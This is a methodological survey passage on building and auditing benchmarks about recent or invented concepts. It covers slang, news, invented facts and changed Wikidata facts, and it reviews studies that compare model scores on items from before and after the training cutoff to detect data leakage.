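Slang sites record new expressions sooner than dictionaries do, because any user can add an entry. For *SLANG*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 7,220 phrases that users had added to Urban Dictionary from January 2022. These entries are later than GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, which they give as April 2021 and Deng and colleagues give as September 2021 for the same version. Filtering by users' votes removed 5,463 phrases, and filtering out offensive content removed another 1,328. A final check for phrases that models already knew removed only 21, leaving 408. The small number removed by this check suggests that the date filter had worked, though a phrase may have been in use before its entry was added.

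Mei and colleagues rewrote the users' definitions and examples in a plain dictionary style. A tested model is given the phrase in use and has to explain it, and a program compares the explanation with several versions of the correct one. GPT-4's score depended heavily on the prompt: it was 47.2% with a direct question and 79.3% with instructions to reason step by step.

They also made a counterfactual set, which keeps each phrase but changes its meaning. They replaced the main things in the definition with unrelated ones, and GPT-4 wrote new examples to match. Training on the real slang doesn't help a model here, since the answer depends on the new example. A much higher score on the real version would suggest that the model had seen the slang before, although an odd or badly written counterfactual could produce the same gap.

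News articles are a much larger source, but models also write poor questions about them. For example, Pęzik and colleagues manually removed a question from their test of effective cutoffs about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which is 5 May every year. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted anyone to be able to create a new benchmark on any day, so their routine process involves no people.

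Their program collects the previous 24 hours of articles from outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and Bloomberg. GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each article, under instructions to choose facts that older training data are unlikely to contain. The same model then checks that each question names people and dates clearly and makes sense without the article. The run of 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 questions and cost $4.21. Since every run produces different questions, each run's set gets a label with the date, the generator's settings and a random code, so that testers can compare models on the same set.

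Four doctoral students judged 92% of a sample of 200 questions to be clear. Four others each checked 25 answers against the articles and found no errors. Yet many of the questions did not require the article. Without it, the smallest Llama model scored 26.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the largest scored 57.2%, and the largest Gemma and Qwen models did nearly as well. With the article, nearly all the models except the smallest scored about 95%.

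The higher scores must come from older knowledge and good guesses. Li, Xu and colleagues point to stories that had been in the news for months. Other questions are about much older facts. Their examples of the program's output include a question about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957). The students rejected a similar question about the birth date of the boxer George Foreman. An article published today can contain many old facts, and the instruction to avoid them didn't work reliably. NewTerm's method is sounder because it tested an older model on each term before writing questions about it. A tester could do the same with news by giving the finished questions to an older model without the article and discarding those it repeatedly answers correctly.

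AntiLeakBench, another automated benchmark, starts from changes in Wikidata. This makes it easier to isolate the new fact, but limits the test to facts that Wikidata records.

### Invented facts and fictional worlds

Benchmarks have used concepts made up by language models since at least *HypoTermQA* (2024), which had GPT-3.5 generate terms and explanations to test whether other models would treat the terms as real. One list of ten includes both "Quantum News Synthesis" and "Quantum Journalism Matrix", which suggests that model-generated concepts can be repetitive.

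A model can also invent events. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) gives a prompt for generating questions about made-up events such as disasters and tournaments, half dated from 2030 to 2035 and half later. The questions are for training a model with a pretend cutoff of December 2035 to reply that it has no record of the earlier events and that the later ones fall after its cutoff. Invented events are convenient here because the model should always decline to answer, so nobody has to establish what happened.

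*Beyond Known Facts* (Amalvy and Huang, 2026) tests how well models extract facts from text, where each fact consists of a subject, a relation, an object and a date. A model that has already memorised a fact might fill in a detail that it failed to extract from the text. Amalvy and Huang therefore needed invented events with definite answers, so they created 4,209 facts set in 2026, starting from YAGO, a database of facts drawn from Wikidata whose coverage ended in 2023.

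To keep a language model's biases out of the data, the procedure instead chose facts using TLogic, a program that learns rules from sequences of past events. A rule might link leaving one organisation to joining another, with a confidence equal to the share of past cases in which it held. For each day of 2026, the procedure picked a relation, such as joining a team, and four possible subjects. TLogic proposed objects to complete the facts, and the procedure kept the valid fact with the highest confidence. The database's own rules excluded impossible facts, such as the city of Taipei becoming somebody's doctoral adviser. In one resulting fact, Jacques Jones joins the Belgian football club Westerlo on 11 January 2026.

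Amalvy and Huang used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, only after this, to turn the facts into short news items. It wrote one for each fact and 852 longer ones that combine two to four facts, for $9.88 in total. Amalvy and Huang found no faults in 30 of the short texts. Of 50 longer ones, 49 contained all the facts but only 41 were fully consistent. Errors included a report dated before the events it described.

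They compared the results with texts that the same model had written about real facts from 2022. The score was F1, which combines the share of extracted facts that are correct with the share of the text's facts that the model found. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 67.9 on the real facts and 61.9 on the invented ones. Part of the gap came from the year alone. Changing the dates of the real facts to 2026 lowered the score by 2.0 points, and changing the dates of the invented facts to 2022 raised it by 2.8.

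Amalvy and Huang plausibly attribute the rest of the gap to the facts being new to the model, but the invented facts may also be stranger than real ones. In a test on known events, TLogic's top ten predictions included a correct answer only 43% of the time. If a text places a player at an unlikely club, a model may make more mistakes even if it never memorised the player's real career. The gap was also much smaller, about one point, on the texts with several facts. The study is therefore stronger evidence that dates affect scores than that memorisation affects them.

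A more ambitious approach is to invent a whole body of knowledge. Human experts wrote the material for *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), spending an average of 20 hours on each of 500 contexts and its tasks. Some contexts are invented, such as the laws and court decisions of a fictional country, under which the model must decide cases. Others alter real material, such as a historical event or a scientific definition. A third group uses real but specialised or recent documents, including research findings and product manuals.

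Dou and colleagues tested ten models on 1,899 tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. When they removed the contexts from a sample of 1,000 tasks, it solved 0.9%. They take this as strong evidence that the tasks require new knowledge. The scoring makes the 0.9% less convincing, because an answer has to meet all of a task's requirements, which average 16.6 per task. An answer could get most of the facts right and still fail for leaving out a code or putting the steps in the wrong order.

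In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) later sorted the requirements by what they test. They found that 55.4% concern local rules, formats and similar obligations, and only 22.6% clearly concern facts. They could not classify the rest with confidence. In their runs, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved 22.55% of the tasks. When it listed the local rules before answering and then checked its draft against them, it solved 28.14%. A model without the context cannot know, for example, that it must print a certain warning label, so it would fail many tasks even if it could guess the facts. The share of factual requirements it meets without the context would therefore be a better measure of how new the material is than the share of tasks it solves.

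### Choosing between real and invented concepts

Testing knowledge requires real concepts, because the right response to a question about an invented term is "I don't know", but a test of skill can use real or invented concepts if each question supplies the facts.

Real concepts have the advantage that someone can check the answers independently. If the generator gets the date of a law wrong, an official record will show the mistake. The laws of a fictional country exist only in the text, so the text cannot contain factual errors about them, but a checker can still find contradictions and questions that the text does not answer. A fictional world can also be consistent but much simpler or odder than a real one, in which case success in it is little evidence of how well a model works with real documents.

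*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* found that most models had trouble telling new real concepts from fictitious ones. Concepts from 2023, two to three years before the models' cutoffs, were just as obscure but, in most of the four fields, easier to tell from fictitious ones. A made-up name is therefore a reasonable substitute for a new concept when a tester wants to see how a model handles something unfamiliar. The result does not show that questions about real and invented concepts are equally difficult.

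Neither kind completely removes the influence of older knowledge. Real news continues old stories, which helped the larger models in OKBench. Altered facts have the opposite effect because they contradict what the model learned. Dou and colleagues point out that a model has to follow the context and not be misled by its training. A low score on such material could mean that the model cannot reason about the new rule, or that it keeps applying the old one. Wholly fictional material largely avoids this conflict if the names are new. For *PhantomBench* (2026), models generated 109,573 supposedly invented concepts, and a check for existing concepts rejected 28.3% of them.

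Invented material has its clearest advantage in testing the newest models, because an older model can write about a fictional country as easily as a newer one can. It also stays usable longer than material about real events if the tester keeps it secret, because nobody else will write about it. Once an invented benchmark is public, though, its texts and answers can leak into training data like any others. Amalvy and Huang released their facts about 2026 in January of that year, so a model trained on later data may have seen them, even though most of the events never happened.

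## How generated items are checked, and how many fail

An item about a recent concept can go wrong in five ways. The concept may not exist, or it may be older than it looks and already in the tested model's training data. The answer key may be wrong. The question may be unclear, with more than one defensible answer. A model may also be able to answer the question without knowing the concept, as with the one about George Foreman's birth date. Each fault needs its own check, because any one of them can make an item useless.

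### Does the concept exist?

The easiest check is to ask a language model whether a concept is real. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* suggests that this works badly for new concepts. The researchers gave eight models only the names of real and invented concepts and asked them to score how real each one seemed. One invented name was "Arctic Cloudberry Ferment", a supposed cosmetic ingredient.

The measure is AUC, which here is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen real concept above a randomly chosen invented one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Every model reached at least 0.98 on long-established concepts, such as creatine. AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for niche concepts from 2023, and from 0.56 to 0.71 for concepts that first became public between February and September 2026, after the models' stated cutoffs. On this newest group, even the best model scored the invented concept above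 the real one in about three out of ten pairs.

The models scored much better on a simpler test, which asked directly whether an invented concept in a listing was real. Most models called it fake in 62% to 95% of trials. But a model that calls every unfamiliar name fake would score equally well, and as a checker it would reject most genuine new concepts too. A model without search is therefore unreliable for checking whether a new concept exists. One with a later training cutoff should do better, except on concepts from the last few months before that cutoff.

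A tester can also look the name up in a large collection of text. *PhantomBench* did this for the opposite purpose, to make sure that its concepts did not exist. A program made candidates by recombining parts of real names. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". The researchers searched for each candidate in Dolma, a corpus of 3.4 billion documents, mostly from the web, and rejected any with even one exact match. This removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates, and 18% of the rejected names appeared more than a thousand times.

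Some existing concepts still got through. Dolma ends in 2023, so it doesn't contain names coined later. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched the web for 2,260 of the surviving concepts and flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. Exact matching also misses spelling variants, such as "constant flow element" for "constantflow element". At least one variant appeared in the corpus for 6.9% of the same 2,260 concepts, though some variants meant something else.

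Corpus lookup is less useful for finding real recent concepts, because a name with no matches in an old corpus may belong to either a new concept or an invented one. To establish that a new concept exists, the tester needs a document about it.

### When did it first become public?

The collection protocol in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* requires a source address and a first public date for every concept, to check that the concept exists and when it became public. Candidates came from primary sources where possible, including notices to the US Food and Drug Administration, suppliers' press releases, scientific papers and the records of state legislatures and city councils.

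Any earlier mention disqualified a concept. Earlier mentions included older patents, trademarks and papers, products relaunched under a new name, and bills that a legislature had carried over or reintroduced. Suppose a company announces a cosmetic ingredient in March 2026 and wins an award for it in June. The first public date would be in March, but a 2024 patent describing the ingredient would disqualify the concept. Most candidates failed this test, so a benchmark built from concepts that seem new could include many older ones if nobody checks for earlier mentions.

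Claude Opus 5.5 searched and checked with a web search tool, and the researchers spot-checked the sources. A spot-check can catch a source that does not support the date, but it can easily miss an earlier source that the search did not find. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out earlier mentions outside search indexes.

A web search limited to the period before an item's supposed date can find earlier mentions, but the results need careful reading because the pages may contain later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved forecasting questions. They searched for pages from before each question opened and used a language model to check them for later information. A third of the 38,879 pages from Google contained later information.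 For 71% of the questions, at least one Google page contained major later information, and for 41% at least one revealed the answer. The corresponding figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%.

Some of these pages had been updated since publication. Others had current headlines in a sidebar; a 2016 article, for example, displayed a link about a missile launch in December 2023. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Such pages make a new concept look old. The problem is smaller for recent dates. When the limit was in 2025, 27% of Google's pages contained later information, compared with 46% for 2021. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching saved copies of the web with reliable dates, as Paleka and colleagues had suggested.

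Testers also have to decide what counts as public. One of the students who checked the news questions in OKBench asked about a bill whose text was public from its introduction in May 2025, but which no newspaper covered until a vote in July. Under the protocol above, its date is in May, which is the safer choice because a web crawler can collect a bill's text before any newspaper covers it.

### Is the answer key right?

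A generator can be made to show where its answer came from. Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, collected 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, including news, company and government documents, and had language models write questions about passages from them. Each answer had to come with exact quotations from the passage. A program then looked for the part of the passage that best matched each quotation, using the score

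2M / (length of the quotation + length of the matching part)

where M is the number of characters that the two have in common, in the same order. A perfect quotation scores 1. The program averages the scores of an answer's quotations and discards the question unless the average is above 0.85.

This check is good at catching invented quotations, but a 100-character quotation with one wrong digit still scores 0.99. Even an exact quotation may not support the answer. The check also doesn't test whether the source is correct, which matters for a benchmark built from the day's news. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that automatic collection can repeat false reports that a newspaper later retracts.

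A key can also be too strict or too easy. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) describes a test for both problems in questions generated from scientific papers. Each key lists two to four claims that a good answer must contain. The researchers generate three test answers: one from the paper, one from a different but valid source, and one with no source. If the answer based on the paper scores below 75%, the key may require the paper's wording. If the answer without a source scores 50% or more, a model can satisfy the key from memory. An expert reviews the flagged keys, and the procedure rejects any edit that raises the score of the answer without a source by more than five points. These checks test whether the key separates informed answers from uninformed ones, but they could still miss a mistake in the paper.

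Human checkers usually compare the answer key with the source. For *AutoBencher* (2024), an earlier system that generated questions from Wikipedia, GPT-4-Turbo selected a paragraph that seemed to answer each question, and crowd workers judged the answer against it. If they couldn't judge the answer from the paragraph, they got the whole article. The error rate was 5%, compared with 1% to 5% for datasets written by people. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) reports accuracy above 96% for its automatically built questions.

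OKBench's result of no errors in 100 answers depends on discounting one student's objections. After reading the articles, all four students chose the same option as the key every time. But when asked whether the article exactly supported the key, one said no for 12 of 25 questions, then explained that they had been unsure of an article's date. Li, Xu and colleagues blame the questionnaire and discount these objections. That seems reasonable, since the student had chosen the same answers as the key, but one person's reading of the instructions could change the error rate from zero to 12%.

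If a model checks the answers instead, it may share the misunderstandings of the model that wrote them.

### Is the question clear?

People disagree more about whether a question is clear than about its answer. OKBench's 92% pass rate for clarity comes from 240 judgments of 200 questions, because two students judged 40 of them. On those 40, the students never both called the same question ambiguous. A single reviewer will therefore miss clarity problems that another would notice, and may report some that nobody else would.

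The students also judged whether each question was fresh, meaning that it depended on that day's news and not on older knowledge. Only 66% of questions passed on both clarity and freshness. The students differed widely on freshness, with one rejecting 4 of 60 questions and another rejecting 26. Li, Xu and colleagues treat clarity as the main measure of quality because freshness is hard to judge. But freshness protects the benchmark from leakage, so the 66% figure, though rough, is more relevant to whether the method works than the pass rate for clarity alone.

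Shashidhar and colleagues ran a larger check, in which twenty trained annotators judged 2,000 questions. A question was valid if at least two of its three annotators found it clear, sensible and answerable from the source alone. About 85% were valid, after the automatic filters had removed some bad ones. None of these criteria directly measures whether the generated answer was correct.

The share of valid questions depended on which model wrote them. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share, 96%, but its questions were the least varied and often asked for routine facts. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, and 81% of them were valid. DeepSeek V3 did well on both measures. Choosing the generator with the fewest rejected questions could therefore produce a narrow benchmark.

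### Can a model answer without knowing the concept?

A closed-book test directly checks whether a model can answer a question without the source. *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions about novels, dropped every question that any of its chosen models answered correctly without the book. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which tests AI systems meant to assist scientists, dropped a multiple-choice question only if both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answered it correctly.

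The choice of rule matters because models can guess correctly. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 58% of the time, so SagaScale's rule would discard many good multiple-choice questions. HeurekaBench's rule would discard fewer by chance, because two models will both guess right only 6% of the time, but it keeps questions that only one model can answer without guessing. Asking each model several times, with the options in a different order each time, would help show which correct answers were guesses.

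Removing the options also helps. Without the article, GPT-4o answered 60% of the OKBench questions correctly when it could choose among four answers, but 18% when it had to write its own. With the article, it scored 97% and 92%. Some of the difference arises because a written answer had to match the key exactly, but the options clearly make the answers much easier to guess.

Li, Xu and colleagues also had people guess the answers before reading the articles. The guessers got 10% right, which the researchers take as confirmation that answering the questions requires the article. However, the guessers could answer "I do not know", and they had read far less old news than a language model has. GPT-4o's scores are better evidence of what a model can work out without the article.

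*OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, found a similar disagreement. Its makers tagged questions that a Claude model could answer without the source fact, and at first limited these to a quarter of the benchmark. They raised the limit to half after finding that models rated more questions as answerable without the source than people did. This kept more questions that can distinguish between models. But if the purpose is to test models on unfamiliar facts, whether a person would have needed the source matters little.

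A closed-book filter also catches only the questions that the filtering models can answer. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which tests whether models can find answers in a collection of documents, removed questions that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer from memory. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could still answer some of the remaining questions from memory. Filtering with a tested model lowers that model's score in particular, because it removes every question the model gets right from memory. It is fairer to filter with older models and publish the tested models' closed-book scores next to their main results.

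Some researchers check whether an event is outside a model's knowledge by asking the model directly instead of testing it. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) needed false claims about events outside GPT-4o-mini's knowledge. The researchers asked the model about 20 events and kept the eight that it placed after its cutoff and could not describe. One was the 2024 Paris Olympics, which people had been writing about for years beforehand. The researchers note that this method relies on the model's own reports, which are often wrong.

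They then asked the model whether it had any basis for judging each claim. It answered that it had none for 55% to 63% of the claims about some events, including the Olympics, but for only 17% of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum, which had long been a subject of conspiracy theories. A model may recognise the kind of story people tell about an event even if its training data didn't cover the event itself. So the closed-book test has to use the finished questions, not just the names of the concepts.

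### Comparing the audits

The table gives the results of several human audits. *MisleadQA* (2026) tests how models cope with misleading context. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) describes three Korean speech benchmarks. They are not about recent concepts, but they show how much the counting method matters. Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance agreement, as the two kappa measures do, but it is more stable when nearly all the labels are the same.

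| Audit | Sample | Annotators | Agreement | Rejected | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MisleadQA* | 150 | 6, two per item | 99.3% of items | 0.7% | three yes-or-no criteria, without outside sources |
| Li, Xu and colleagues, answers | 100 | 4, one per item | not applicable | 0% (12% with the disputed answers) | whether the article supports the key |
| Li, Xu and colleagues, questions | 200 | 4, two per item for 40 items | no item called ambiguous by both | 8% | clarity |
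| the same questions | 200 | the same | two items called not fresh by both | 34% | clarity and freshness |
| *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* | 360 | 4, two per item | 92.1% of items, AC1 0.91 | 8.8% | whether the item is answerable |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | 2,000 | 20, three per item | AC1 0.71 | about 15% | clear, sensible and answerable from the source |
| Deng and colleagues | 1,800 (all items) | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.70 | 19% | whether people's answers match the key |

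The audits don't show that MisleadQA's items are 20 times better than YourBench's, because the annotators judged items by different criteria. The choice of criteria can change the result considerably. In OKBench, adding freshness as a criterion raised the share of rejected questions from 8% to 34%. The audits also came at different stages. MisleadQA's annotators checked a sample of the released items, but Deng and colleagues used people as one of the filters, so their 19% describes the questions before the worst ones were removed.

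The rule for combining annotators' judgments can affect the failure rate just as much. In the Korean audit, an item passed only if both annotators accepted it, and 8.8% failed. The annotators disagreed about 7.9% of the items, so only 0.9% would have failed if both had to reject an item. Shashidhar and colleagues instead used a majority of three.

High agreement does not show that the annotators were right. MisleadQA's annotators worked in the researchers' own group and could not consult outside material, so a plausible false statement might have fooled both. Human-written items can also fail about as often as generated ones. In one of the Korean benchmarks, 89.7% of the human-written items were answerable, compared with 90.0% of the model-generated items.

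A small audit is good at finding common faults but much less good at showing that faults are rare. If a fault affects 5% of a benchmark, a random sample of 100 items will contain at least one example 99% of the time. But even if all 100 answers in the OKBench sample were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean about 70 wrong answers in the run of 2,350 questions. The uncertainty is somewhat greater because each student's 25 questions came from only five articles, and one misunderstood article can cause errors in several questions.

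For *SagaScale*, 95 of 100 sampled items were fully correct, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Shashidhar and colleagues checked 2,000 questions, which gives a much narrower range for their overall error rate, roughly 13% to 17%. But those questions came from 26 generators, or about 77 questions each if they were evenly divided. That is enough to distinguish o3-mini's 96% pass rate from Qwen's 81%, but not from Gemini 2.0 Flash's 91%.

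Auditing a sample also leaves the bad items outside that sample in the benchmark. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score 95%, and a lead of two or three points near the top may come from giving the same wrong answers as the key. To rank models this close, the tester has to check every item, or at least every item on which the leading models disagree with each other or with the key.

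## Results on items from before and after the cutoff

To test whether leakage raises a model's scores, researchers build items in the same way from dated sources and compare the model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) calls this temporal analysis. Checking items one by one can show that a question is sound, but not whether leakage raised scores. If the two groups differ only in whether the model could have seen them in training, the size of any drop after the cutoff shows how much leakage added to the earlier scores. Studies disagree about whether scores drop, largely because the groups usually differ in other ways too.

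Comparing a model's results on items from before and after its training cutoff is a natural experiment, because the cutoff date sorts the items into groups without an experimenter assigning them. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large experiment of this kind in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, using programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site, and mathematical puzzles from Project Euler. Both sites had published new problems for more than a decade before September 2021, the cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and continued afterwards.

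Roberts and colleagues counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how many copies a web crawler might have collected. They then fitted a regression to estimate how pass rates varied with the GitHub count, the site's own difficulty rating, and whether the problem came out after the cutoff, each with the other two held fixed. Problems with higher GitHub counts had higher pass rates, but only if they dated from before the cutoff. If popular problems were simply easier, the models should have done better on them after the cutoff as well. The newer problems had less time to accumulate copies, which makes a link harder to detect among them, but this result is still better evidence of leakage than a drop in the average pass rate.

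### Questions from changed facts

*AntiLeakBench*, presented at the 2025 ACL conference on language processing, makes the comparison using facts that have changed. Its program reads Wikidata, where each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Lionel Messi, "member of sports team" and Paris Saint-Germain. Many facts also have start and end dates. The program groups facts that share a subject and relation, sorts them by start date, and looks for a new object after a chosen cutoff, such as Inter Miami in Messi's case. It skips cases where the object changes back, as when a player returns to a former club.

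Next, the program looks for a document supporting the new fact by searching the relevant Wikipedia article's revision history for a version saved after the fact's start date. It keeps that version if the summary mentions both Messi and Inter Miami. No language model writes any of the text. Each relation has a fixed question template, which here gives "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?", and any name that Wikidata lists for the club counts as correct. Harder versions add three, five or seven unrelated articles, or combine facts by asking who coaches Messi's team.

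The multiple-choice version has four options: the correct answer, the outdated answer, "Unknown", and a random answer from another question. In the question about Messi's team, the random option is "Prime Minister of Romania", which a model can rule out from the question alone.

Three graduate students checked 100 single-fact questions and 100 chained ones. On average, they judged the document sufficient to answer 97.3% of the single-fact questions and the answer correct for 96.7%. For the chained questions, the figures were 98.7% and 97.3%.

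The researchers tested 12 models, giving each the supporting article along with the question. They tested the five older models, most with a listed cutoff of September 2022, on facts from 2022, grouped into two-month intervals. They tested the seven newer models on facts from May 2023 to July 2024, grouped into three-month intervals. Most models scored lower on facts from after their cutoffs. Vicuna's scores began to fall around September 2022, and GPT-4o mini's stayed level until its cutoff in October 2023 and then fell. Some models' scores fell before their cutoffs, which the researchers plausibly attribute to thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff.

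On the multiple-choice questions, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. A drop of 5.5 points in one model could be chance, because the newer period has 819 single-fact questions, or about 160 per interval if they are evenly spread. Mistral-Nemo's listed cutoff is April 2024, so only one interval falls entirely after it. Several models showed similar declines, which is more convincing evidence than the decline in any one model.

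### Leakage or an outdated belief?

The researchers conclude that leakage inflated the earlier scores and that the later scores are more accurate. But Mistral-Nemo's errors suggest that conflicts between the article and what the model learned in training also contributed to the difference. The model's combined share of "Unknown" and random answers fell from 2.6% to 1.2%, so outdated answers account for the whole increase in errors. What the model learned can agree with the article when a fact predates the cutoff, but for a later fact, it may have learned that Messi plays in Paris while the article places him in Miami.

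Memory can therefore raise the earlier score and lower the later one. Suppose Mistral-Nemo would score 88% on facts for which it had learned no earlier answer. Memory would then have added 3 points before the cutoff and subtracted 2.5 points after it, and leakage would explain only about half of the drop. The later score measures whether a model follows a document that contradicts what it learned, which is useful but different from how well it reads about something unfamiliar. Questions about facts with no predecessor, such as the first coach of a new club, would measure that separately.

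*LiveMedBench* (2026) tests models on dated medical cases. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set, and the largest drop was 3.99%. *LiveMedBench* attributes the drops to both leakage and outdated medical knowledge. A model may score lower on newer cases because it recommends last year's treatment, even if it never memorised a test case.

Outdated beliefs are a less likely explanation for the results in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which tests models on repairing Linux kernel crashes. Gemini 3 Pro resolved crashes at a 6.85% higher rate when developers had fixed them before its cutoff rather than after, and it produced repairs almost the same as the developers' at a 22.73% higher rate. Harder bugs after the cutoff could lower both rates, but the large difference in near-copies is what one would expect if the model had seen the original fixes.

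### Is AntiLeakBench "strictly contamination-free"?

*AntiLeakBench* describes its benchmark as "strictly contamination-free". The paper criticises LiveBench and similar projects for collecting new text without checking whether it contains new knowledge, since a new exam question can repeat an old one. Its method is stricter because every question depends on a fact that changed, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer was absent from the training data.

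A start date in Wikidata records when a fact became true, but the fact may have been public earlier. Messi announced in June 2023 that he would join Inter Miami, and signed in July. Alexander Stubb, who appears in another of the benchmark's questions, won Finland's presidential election in February 2024 and took office in March. A model whose training data ended between the two dates in either example could have learned the answer, even though the program would treat the fact as new.

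The chained questions offer an even weaker guarantee against leakage, because only the first fact has to be new. One asks for the citizenship of the head coach of American football player Marquez Valdes-Scantling's team. The answer is the United States, which a model could guess without knowing the team. The guarantee also depends on knowing the training cutoffs, and the researchers had to estimate three of the twelve.

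### Studies that found no drop

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 models on 480 questions about the knowledge that different occupations require. The questions come from the websites of regulators, licensing boards and professional bodies, and the models answered them without the source. Fourteen of the 15 did at least as well on questions whose sources dated from after the model's cutoff as on earlier ones. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 77.8% on the later questions and 59.3% on the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.1 points lower on the later questions.

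This is weaker evidence against leakage than it first appears, because it rests on few questions and many of their dates were assumed. Only three questions came after GPT-5.4's cutoff. The model answered each of them three times, so its 77.8% is seven correct answers out of nine. Krishnan and colleagues could date only 219 of the 480 questions. They took the year from the web address for 86 and assumed a date based on the website for the other 133. They acknowledge that the small samples make the comparison uncertain.

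Some of the cutoffs also appear to be too early. Krishnan and colleagues use January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a year before its training data ends. The model scored 76.5% on the "later" questions and 56.1% on the earlier ones, but all of the questions may date from before its actual cutoff.

The question filter probably hides leakage too. It rejected any question that GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could all answer without the source. Models are more likely to know older material, so the filter should remove more of the easy questions from before the cutoffs, leaving a harder set.

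Some of the rules may also be much older than the pages. One question asks a veterinarian about the exposure limit for halogenated anaesthetic gases, which is 2 parts per million over an hour. That limit dates from a 1977 US government recommendation.

In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took more care to compare tasks of similar difficulty. They gave AI agents, which can write and run code, research questions from 30 published studies of language models. The agents designed and ran experiments, and their conclusions received an F1 score for how well they matched the original findings. Wang, Bai and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by the number of steps in the experiment, the controls it needed and the complexity of the analysis. Within each level of difficulty, they then compared scores on tasks from before and after the cutoff. The number of tasks is in brackets.

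| Model | Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

When split by difficulty, three of the six scores went up and three went down. Across all difficulties, GPT-5 averaged about 44 on the earlier tasks and 30 on the later ones, but a third of the earlier tasks were easy, compared with one in twelve of the later ones. If the earlier tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the later ones, GPT-5 would have averaged about 37 on them, so the change in mix explains roughly half of the gap.

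Most of the remaining gap comes from 13 tasks of medium difficulty. When Wang, Bai and colleagues added ten tasks from other areas of machine learning, GPT-5's drop on medium tasks shrank from 21.4 points to 6.9. They conclude that there is no strong sign of leakage, but say they cannot rule it out. They also argue that remembering a paper is of limited use, since an agent still has to run the experiments. I put less weight on this argument because the score compares only the agent's conclusion with the paper, so an agent that remembered the finding could state it whatever its experiments showed.

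Two other comparisons provide little evidence. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, found no systematic advantage for older threads. But the older threads came from Stack Exchange between 2008 and 2018 and the newer ones from Hacker News in early 2026, so a difference between the sites could have hidden an effect. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1's success rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for the earlier period, with a 95% interval from 5.3 points lower to 8.5 points higher. According to the paper, even this interval does not limit the possible effect of leakage, because the two periods also differ in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

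### When later items are harder

A change in difficulty can also produce a drop without any leakage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, gave models a program and a path through it (the sequence of statements that run and the choices made at each branch) and asked for an input that makes the program follow that path. The programs came from solutions to problems on LeetCode, a coding-practice site, so a model could have seen them in training.

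OpenAI's o3-mini, with a cutoff of October 2023, succeeded on 52.8% of the paths from before that month and 46.9% of those from after it. The drop could come from leakage or from longer paths, since the average path also grew from 220 statements to 289 and models generally do worse on longer paths.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also ran models whose cutoffs came after the whole collection, which ended in April 2024. Those models could have seen both groups, so leakage should not make their scores fall in October 2023. Yet o4-mini fell by 16.0 points, GPT-OSS-120B by 7.4 and DeepSeek-R1 by 5.8, while Qwen3-thinking rose by 0.3. The leakage effect can be estimated by subtracting the change in the comparison models from the change in the tested one:

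estimated effect = drop in the model with the early cutoff − average drop in the models with later cutoffs

The difference is 5.9 − 7.2, or −1.3 points, which gives no sign that leakage helped o3-mini. This estimate is rough because the comparison models' results differ so much. GPT-OSS-120B is also a doubtful choice because it may have been trained on few of the later programs. Its stated cutoff is later, but Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge of the news drops in September 2023. Still, this is a better test than looking at o3-mini alone, and anyone with access to a newer model can add it with little extra work.

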